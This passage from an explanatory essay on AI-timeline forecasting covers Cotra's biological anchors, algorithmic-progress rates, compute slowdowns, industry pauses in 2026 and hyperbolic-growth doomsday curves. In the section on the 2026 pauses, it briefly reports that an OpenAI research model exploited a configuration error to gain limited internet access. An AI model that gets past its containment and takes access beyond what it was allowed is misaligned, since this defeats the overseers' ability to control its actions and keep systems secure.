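| Algorithmic progress per year | Years if computing power grows 3.75x a year | Years if computing power is constant |
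|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 9.7 | 145 |
| 3x | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| 6x | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| 16x | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 60x | 2.6 | 3.4 |

While computing power keeps growing, raising the rate of software progress from 3x to 60x brings the date forward by about three years. If computing power stops growing, the same change brings it forward by nine years, and a rate near the bottom of the published range would delay it by more than a century. The last column assumes that algorithms would keep improving without more computation. This is too optimistic if most gains need larger models, because software progress would then slow as well when computing power stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the rate of software progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating.

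### Whether scaling since 2020 has settled the dispute

Since 2020, developers have improved AI mainly by training larger neural networks on more and better data, without copying the brain or understanding it in the detail Allen discussed. The remaining route is to build something equivalent from scratch, which Allen also thought unlikely, partly because AI research did not seem to be improving exponentially, but on the measures above it now is. There is also less reason for Lanier's worry about brittle code. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system whose age Lanier complained about.

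People who think known methods suffice can cite this record. Genewein and colleagues write that the likely design of a human-level system is "more concrete than ever", though not certain. They think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade without a major obstacle, and that systems could generate their own training data if the supply from people runs out. Growth in training computation has slowed recently, but Epoch AI observes that capabilities still improved over the past year, probably because of better data. If this continues, S depends on steady engineering, and the date should be off by years rather than decades.

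Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, has long argued that large language models alone cannot reach human-level intelligence. He says a machine needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves in order to plan, and learning to predict text does not provide one. The uneven pattern of recent progress gives this view some support. Gains have been largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and a model can practise until it succeeds. A system cannot learn to run a hospital ward this way, because the hospital cannot let it fail repeatedly. Genewein and colleagues consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade.

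Measurements of algorithmic progress are not enough to tell which of these positions is right. They track how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, and some model must already have reached that level. A rate of 3x or 60x therefore does not show whether the same methods can produce an ability that no model has. More effective compute also may not raise capability in proportion, since each further gain may need ten times as much as the last.

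Evidence about where past efficiency gains came from is more useful here, but it conflicts. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to many small changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gain to the move to the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. A forecaster can extend a trend made up of many small changes with some confidence, but if two ideas account for most of a decade's progress, the trend is little help in predicting when the next such idea will come.

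## Why did a detailed forecast of 2020 put the date in the 2050s?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) combined hardware and software trends to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Later accounts put her median at 2050 or 2053. Other people have since changed her inputs or extended her model, and their medians range from 2030 to about 2090. Cotra spent most of her effort estimating how much computation it would take to train such an AI, but the date turned out to depend far more on growth rates that she had spent much less time on.

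### The calculation

Strictly, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, and used that year as an estimate of when it would arrive. Let R be the computation that training would take with the methods of 2020, and let A be the factor by which better algorithms have since reduced it. A developer who spends S dollars on computing, at C FLOP per dollar, can train the model once

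S × C ≥ R / A.

Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the yearly output of the largest economy, and grow by 3 per cent a year after that. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three and a half years. She used a single number for each of these rates, but for R she built a probability distribution that spans more than twenty orders of magnitude. She based it on comparisons between training an AI and six quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

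### Six anchors

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. This gave 10²⁷ FLOP, but she doubted that so little would be enough. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train, and companies would have spent far more to get a transformative AI. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and assigned less probability to figures between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which raised this anchor's median to 10²⁸.

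The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, a period of roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a tiny worm, with 10²¹ of them alive at a time and each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than her figure for all living people. Over the whole period, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

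Three more anchors concern a neural network of about the brain's size. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train it with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵃ.

F is the computation for one second of thinking at human speed, which Cotra put at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. H is the effective horizon, the length of experience the network needs before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. KPᵃ is the number of such experiences, and K and a are constants she estimated from existing models. A network that learns to predict the next word gets a signal almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait years. With a horizon of 32 seconds, 10³¹ FLOP is enough for about 30 trillion such experiences. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and divided its possible values into short,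 medium and long.

For the genome anchor, she kept the long horizon but cut the parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains, and researchers might find a way to do the same. She was sceptical because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in existing networks.

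| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | no figure | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She regarded the long horizon as a cautious default and thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that the computation it implied, or less, would be enough. She considered the medium horizon most likely because researchers can often shorten the wait for feedback. They can train a model to imitate experts, have people rate its individual steps, or break a long task into short ones. She gave a 10 per cent chance that even the evolution anchor was too low and said 25 per cent would also be defensible.

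The first three anchors in the table hold 35 per cent of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65 per cent. The midpoint therefore falls within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median date is roughly the year in which somebody can afford the computation that anchor requires.

### From 2053 to 2030

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023. Cotra had assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates. Davidson made both depend on how much research people and machines do, so that progress speeds up as spending rises and as AI takes over research tasks. He defined AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and guessed that it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do a fifth of those tasks. AI systems between those two levels would already be speeding up the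 research. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data on the years since 2020. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. But computing power alone grew that fast, and algorithmic progress contributed another factor of 3.0, for total growth of about 10.7-fold a year. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Davidson's changes to the model account for ten of the 23 years between this date and Cotra's, and the newer data accounts for the other thirteen.

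Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which let developers get more computation from the same chips. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed to be about 1.3x a year instead of 3x. That error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

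Cotra had warned that, of the four parts of her model, she had "spent the least time" on this one. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found a halving time of 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but can't yet measure progress towards a transformative AI, which might also need advances in several areas at once. Even 1.7x would have been well short of 3x, and Alexander attributes the rest of the error to how easy the study's task was. The 3x figure is only one of several widely differing estimates, so the date of 2030 is no more certain than that rate.

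### Which inputs moved the date

A rough calculation reproduces most of this shift. The largest models of 2020 had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6x a year, it reaches that level in 21 years, in about 2041, whereas at 10.7x a year it takes 11 years and gets there in 2031.

Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because her growth rates fall over time. From 2025, her assumptions about spending and hardware, combined with 1.3x a year for algorithms, give growth of about 2.4x a year. Once spending reaches its ceiling and grows only as fast as the economy, the combined rate drops to about 1.8x.

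A tenfold error in the computation required moves the forecast date by one year when growth is 10.7x a year, almost two years at 3.6x and four years at 1.8x. The anchors therefore matter little unless growth is slow.

The anchors also partly cancel out. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates, because the anchors that require less compute made the date earlier and those that require more made it later. He is unsure whether Cotra designed the average well or was lucky. Removing anchors from only one side would have a larger effect. Without the three that require the least compute, the midpoint would lie between the medium and long horizons, which are 3.5 orders of magnitude apart. At 1.8x a year, covering that whole distance takes fourteen years.

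Different growth rates can also push the date back. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's distribution for the computation required to build a transformative AI but takes the other inputs from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Their predictions for hardware prices, spending and algorithms differed substantially from hers, and they move the median to about 2090, forty years later than in her forecast.

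The anchors are harder to check than the growth rates. Alexander thinks recent models have ruled out the short horizon, because they can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns, not how long a task it can do once trained. If models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, that could equally be evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than she expected. At Crox's rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025 and will not reach the short-horizon anchor's until about 2028. The absence of transformative AI so far is therefore some evidence against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra already thought unlikely, but little evidence for or against the others.

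### What the critics got right

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered the rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms as fixed numbers. He also thought that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed, and that transformative AI might need less computation than a brain, where she had assumed ten times more. With these and other changes, his version had a median of 2036, even though he expected hardware to improve slightly more slowly than she did.

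*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also objects to the fixed rates, but draws a different conclusion. Cotra had expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, although over the previous decade it had taken about three and a half. The comment gives an 80 per cent chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic, and argues that a proper allowance for uncertainty would make her forecast wider and later. Before reading the report, its author had believed that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and afterwards saw no reason to narrow that range much.

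Both are right about the fixed rates, which leave out much of the uncertainty. A wait of 21 years at the expected rate of growth becomes ten and a half years if effective compute gains orders of magnitude twice as fast, and 42 years if it gains them half as fast. For computing power alone, an older projection by Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2050 at anywhere from 10³¹·⁸ to 10³⁸·⁹ FLOP, which extends from the short-horizon anchor to beyond the long-horizon one.

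However, uncertainty about growth makes an early arrival more likely as well as a late one, as a reader pointed out in reply to the comment. The reader added that specialised chips might make computation for AI get cheaper faster than computation in general. Since 2020, the reply has held up better than the forecast of slower hardware. Crox found Cotra's estimate of how fast the price of computation would fall roughly correct, and her forecast had given too little probability to early dates.

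The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, people will eventually have enough for any anchor, even the evolution one. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor strikes the Earth, and that Cotra's model still helps to find the year. But a failure of Moore's law is far more likely than a meteor strike. In a discussion of the comment, a reader who works in the chip industry observed that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the whole world's yearly output by about 2080. At least one of the trends would have to break well before then, which makes the late part of Cotra's forecast less reliable than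 the early part.

Nostalgebraist was right on the general point that a model with many parts can depend on one or two of them. He mentioned algorithmic progress, almost in passing, as another weakly supported input, and it later proved to be the most important one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method. He saw no reason to think that the computation used by a brain or by evolution is much of a guide to what an AI would need. He also expected a new approach to AI that nobody could model as a steady improvement in algorithms, just as nobody in 1900 could have used engine prices to predict when people would fly. If the existing approach was not going to succeed until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find a better one first. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answers that most of this criticism concerns assumptions the report explicitly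 does not make. He used the model to set rough bounds, such as a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100, and did not expect anyone to build such an AI in the way the model describes.

The objection to the anchors weakens Karnofsky's use of the model less than it weakens a precise median. Yudkowsky's argument about new approaches still applies, because a better method would make Karnofsky's bounds too late as well. Alexander finds that no such break has occurred so far, since progress has come mainly from more computation and steadily better algorithms. He still thinks Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date was sound, because it required only that either the existing approach succeed sooner than Cotra thought or researchers replace it.

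### Twenty years too late?

Alexander describes Cotra's conclusion as "twenty years too late". He is comparing it with newer forecasts, which he says range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, not with the arrival of transformative AI, which has not happened. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, with a 35 per cent chance by 2036. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of this kind now give central estimates in the 2030s. The newer forecasts have better data, but many of them share her method, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it works.

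The data since 2020 show that one of Cotra's inputs was wrong for those years, but not that the faster growth will last. Suppose effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until the start of 2026 and then 1.8-fold a year, the rate that follows from her assumptions once spending reaches its ceiling. It would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2047.

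## Could a slowdown or a decision to stop delay it by decades?

The slowdown that delays Cotra's medium-horizon anchor until 2047 would happen for economic reasons, as spending on computing reached a ceiling. People could also slow AI down on purpose, as two leading developers did in 2026, but their pauses caused delays of weeks or months. A delay of decades would require a lasting change, such as an international ban that governments enforce for many years or a permanent fall in the growth of computing power. The length of the delay from a permanent fall depends mainly on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without much more computing power to test them on.

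### Why spending cannot keep growing this fast

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 10x a year, which they get by multiplying the yearly rates for cheaper computation (1.5x), investment (2.5x) and algorithms (3x). Computation has been getting cheaper at roughly the 1.5x rate for sixty years. Investment accounts for almost two fifths of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and it cannot outgrow the economy for long.

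According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing, and developers expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the cost of a run grew 2.5x a year from $500 million, it would reach about $300 billion in seven years, or roughly 1 per cent of yearly US output, the ceiling that Cotra assumed. The industry as a whole has less room to grow, because it already invests hundreds of billions of dollars. A yearly budget of $500 billion growing at the same rate would exceed world output, somewhat over $100 trillion, within six years.

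Electricity sets a similar limit. Companies are now building data centres that draw a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. If a one-gigawatt site's demand for power grew as fast as spending, after nine years it would need as much electricity as the world generates today. More efficient chips would postpone that point by some years. The supply of AI chips has grown partly because manufacturers switched existing capacity to AI. Once AI takes up most of that capacity, supply can grow only as fast as they build new factories.

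Investment could also stall before it reaches any of these limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many companies struggle to put AI to use, so investors' returns are uncertain. If the revenue does not come, developers may cut their spending sharply, and the computation used in the largest training runs would no longer grow about 5x a year.

A crash need not delay the date much if growth then resumes. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a single cut by a factor of k delays the date by log k / log g years. At 10x annual growth, a cut in computing power to a tenth of its former level causes a one-year delay. A permanent fall in the growth rate delays the date far more, because it slows all the growth that remains.

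### Soon or much later

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times more effective compute than developers have now. If effective compute grows 10x a year, they will get there in six years. If investment stops growing but chips and algorithms keep improving, growth falls to 4.5x a year and the wait is about nine years. If algorithms stop improving too, cheaper chips alone provide growth of 1.5x a year, and the wait is 34 years.

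Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude remain. Suppose a forecaster thinks the gap is equally likely to be any size up to ten orders of magnitude, and expects five more years of growth at 10x a year followed by growth at 1.5x a year. Each order of magnitude takes one year during the fast growth and almost six years afterwards. Half of the probability therefore falls in the first five years, at 10 per cent a year, and the other half is spread over the next 28 years, at less than 2 per cent a year. This is why some people expect the event either soon or much later.

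The argument depends on algorithmic progress slowing along with investment. If it doesn't slow, growth after the fifth year is 4.5x a year and a tenfold increase takes a year and a half. The second half of the probability then falls within about eight years, so the forecast has no long gap.

Genewein and colleagues take this more optimistic view of algorithms. They calculate that even with no growth in investment, the cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But the calculation covers only work AI can already do, and new abilities may still need larger models and expensive experiments.

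### If algorithms depend on computing power

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out what happens if computing power limits research on algorithms. They start from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Between 2019 and 2025, models' time horizon, meaning the length of the software tasks they could complete half the time, doubled about every seven months, while computing power also grew at a steady rate.

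Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for the computation used in training and A for the efficiency of the algorithms:

Y = F(AC).

The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the computation that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much more progress they get from more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers do not appear in the equation, because Whitfill and his co-authors assume that computation is the bottleneck and that more or better researchers would not help.

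Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If developers also split their computing power between training and experiments in constant proportions, then every input to the model grows with total computing power, and so does the time horizon. When growth in computing power, measured in orders of magnitude a year, halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

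This lengthens the wait in the example of six orders of magnitude. If investment stops growing, computing power grows 1.5x a year instead of 3.75x, which is 31 per cent of the former rate when measured in orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, so the wait becomes about twenty years, compared with nine if algorithms keep improving at their former pace.

The result holds only if every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within families, and for 95 per cent after a correction for models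 trained on too little or too much data for their size. They estimate that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

To turn the model into dates, they used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030, which the news site The Information had reported. On those figures, OpenAI's computing power keeps growing at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that growth continues after 2030 at its 2029 to 2030 rate and that chips keep getting cheaper as before. The table compares the resulting dates with those from simply continuing the past trend.

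| Length of task | Success rate | Returns to more computation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | constant | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | constant | 7 years |
| One week | 50% | diminishing | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because models have covered less of the distance to them when the slowdown begins. Going from a working week to a working month takes about two doublings, or fourteen months on the old trend. The slowdown adds two years to that stage, so it takes roughly three years instead of one. The last row allows for the shortfall among the largest models, and the difference between two years and seven shows how much the delay depends on that shortfall.

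Adding researchers to the model as an input changes little. Even with two thirds of the weight on labour and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth in computing power cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent. But the model counts only human researchers, and assumes that AI systems won't take over the research and speed it up without more hardware. Its trend also ends in 2025. If time horizons have grown faster since then, models will pass more of the milestones before 2028, and the delays will be shorter.

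### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training its most capable models for less than a month, tightened its security and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on safety can keep up. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November,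 he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's steps so far are modest by comparison. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days.

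Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI will need six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. The true delay would be smaller in both cases, since a company can keep working with its older models while it waits.

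Outsiders also have no good way to check these delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blog's author still believes the company moved something, because its prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November.

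Progress can also speed up overall despite a pause. The Straits Times reports that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that pace continued for a year, Anthropic would make almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate, and a six-week delay would cancel only a small part of the gain.

Governments have shown little interest in slowing AI development. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Some members of the US Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders that would permanently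 ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes another member, Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development. A ban could delay the date by far more than any company's waiting period, but Congress would have to pass it against the president's stated position, and it would not bind China.

### What could cost decades

A country that slows down alone can do so only until its rivals catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses this point against Amodei. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume, but no faster than necessary to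 stay ahead.

One proposal is meant to make such an agreement hard to break by limiting what new chips can do. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested a pause of about ten years, which two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs, so even a large number of them would be of little use for building a successor. Only a few firms control the main steps of chip production, so governments would have to enforce the rule in only a few places. They would still have to deal with the training chips that already exist.

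Even a ban that everyone obeyed for ten years might delay the singularity by less than ten years. If manufacturers kept improving their inference chips by 1.5x a year, they could apply much of what they had learned to training chips when the ban ended. Ten years of such improvement is a factor of 58, which equals almost two years of progress at 10x a year. A ban would delay the singularity by decades only if governments renewed it for decades, or if people stopped wanting to build such systems in the meantime.

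Even without an agreement to slow down, a war could interrupt the supply of chips. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and a conflict there could stop production for years. The delay would be roughly the length of the interruption plus the time needed to regain the lost capacity. Suppose the world got no new chips for five years and lost nine tenths of its AI computers. If effective compute then grew 10x a year again, recovery would take about one year, for a total delay of about six years. If it grew only 1.5x a year, recovery would take almost six years, for a total of almost eleven, and progress after that would also be slower.

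A nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic could delay the singularity much longer, because people would first have to rebuild an economy that can make advanced chips. That might take decades or centuries, or might never happen. Trends in computing don't help estimate such a delay.

These possibilities affect a forecast's late tail much more than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that the event comes by 2040 if nothing interferes, then adds a 10 per cent chance of a ban or disaster that rules it out until 2070. The chance of arrival by 2040 falls only to 45 per cent, but the forecaster must now give the years after 2070 a substantial probability, even if technical trends alone made such a late date very unlikely.

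### Better algorithms on the same hardware

A ban on new training chips would not stop researchers from improving algorithms. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, ten years of progress on fixed hardware would multiply effective compute by about 59,000. A hardware freeze would then about double the wait, moving an event five years away to ten and a half years away, and one thirty years away to 63. The freeze would therefore delay an event by decades only if the event was already decades away.

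The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithms gives a very different result. With E fixed, new ideas keep getting harder to find, and the number of experiments doesn't grow to compensate. If β is 1, a value chosen here only to simplify the arithmetic, the factor A^(1−β) drops out and algorithms gain the same fixed amount every year. Starting from a pace of 3x a year, they would be about twelve times as efficient after ten years, compared with 59,000 times if the 3x pace continued. A gain of six orders of magnitude would then take too long to matter to a forecast.

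Neither calculation exactly describes a real freeze. Developers could shift computers from serving customers to running experiments, so E could grow for a while even if total computing power did not. AI systems might also get more out of each experiment than people do. But the 3x rate comes from a period when computing power was growing, so it may be a poor guide to research on fixed hardware. Even the present rate is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues use time horizons to estimate it at 3.5x a year, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2x to 37x.

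The record since 2019 cannot show which of these views is right, because computing power, research staff and time horizons all grew together. A controlled experiment would be more informative. A laboratory could give equally skilled teams the same problem and deadline but different amounts of computing power, then measure how much each team improved the algorithms. If a team with a tenth of the computing power achieved nearly as much, a hardware limit would not slow research much. The laboratory would also have to test the improvements on large models, since some methods that help a small model do little for a large one.

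Developers whose access to chips has grown at different rates offer a natural comparison, especially Chinese companies under American export controls. But a company with few chips may appear to make rapid progress on algorithms when it is only catching up with a better-equipped rival. If growth in computing power does slow after 2028 at both OpenAI and its rivals, this problem will be smaller because there will be fewer discoveries to copy.

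## Does the long record of human growth point to a date?

The dates so far have come from trends in computing. An older method extrapolates the growth of human population or economic output. That growth has sped up over thousands of years, and some curves that fit it reach infinity within the lifetime of people now alive. Neither population nor output can become infinite, so growth must stop following such a curve by the date it reaches infinity. These curves don't include machine intelligence, so anyone who uses one to date the singularity must also assume that AI will keep growth accelerating.

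### The doomsday of 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99.

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until a date that the fit put at 2026.87, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way. The decimal falls in mid-November, and the three engineers chose Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, as a joke. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves, and it becomes infinite when τ reaches zero. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. The engineers based their formula on the idea that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the limits of its environment.

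That day has passed. The table compares the formula with population figures up to 1999 from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) and the 2023 figure from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
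| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.06 |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still larger than the formula predicted. Yet *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts its departure from the curve soon after 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s. The growth rate explains most of the difference between these dates. The formula implies yearly growth of 0.99/τ, where τ is the number of years left until doomsday. That was 1.7 per cent in 1968, when actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent. From about 1980 the formula required more than 2.1 per cent, while actual growth was falling. But the population was already above the formula's prediction by then,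 and it stayed above it until the 1990s.

The formula is wrong even allowing for its stated margin of error. If the date moves to 2032, the late end of the margin, the formula still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026. The margin covers only how precisely the data fix the date if the population keeps growing in the same way, not the chance that this pattern ends. Von Foerster and colleagues recognized this, writing that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and urged people to limit families to just over two children. Birth rates then fell, so the condition was not met.

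### From an equation to a date

The same kind of date comes out of any hyperbolic growth. With the exponent p from the first section written as 1 + ε, the equation is

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε greater than 0,

where A is the size of the population or economy and c is a constant. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA / (cA^(1+ε)). Adding up these times from the present size A₀ to infinity gives

T* = 1 / (ε c A₀^ε).

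The expression cA₀^ε is the present growth rate, g, so the wait until the singularity is 1/(εg). In the 1960 population formula, ε is about 1.01, and the population grew by about 1.5 per cent that year, which gives a wait of 66 years. For an economy that now grows by 3 per cent a year, the wait is about 33/ε years.

| ε | Years until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
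| 0.4 | 83 |
| 0.2 | 167 |
| 0.1 | 333 |
| 0.01 | 3,333 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.9 delays the date by less than four years, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 delays it by 167 years. It is very hard to tell whether ε is 0.2 or 0.1. After the economy doubles, which takes about twenty years, its growth rate will have risen from 3 per cent to 3.4 per cent if ε is 0.2, and to 3.2 per cent if ε is 0.1, a difference that a single recession could hide.

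*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI research and shows that the average wait can be infinite, even when the event is certain to happen, if ε may be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose growth is now 3 per cent and a forecaster thinks ε is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The median wait is then 67 years, but there is a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 333 years and a 1 per cent chance of waiting more than 3,333. Waits ten times as long are only ten times less likely, so the average is infinite.

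### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason to expect an ε of about 1 for most of history. Johansen and Sornette set out his model in three equations:

Y/L = ȳ,

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α),

dA/dt = BLA.

Y is total output, L is population and A is now the level of technology. The other symbols are constants, with α between 0 and 1. According to the first equation, output per person stays at ȳ, the minimum people need to live, because any surplus leads to more surviving children. In the second, output depends on technology and labour, but doubling the number of workers alone less than doubles it. In the third, more people have more ideas and build on the ideas they already have. Eliminating Y and A leaves

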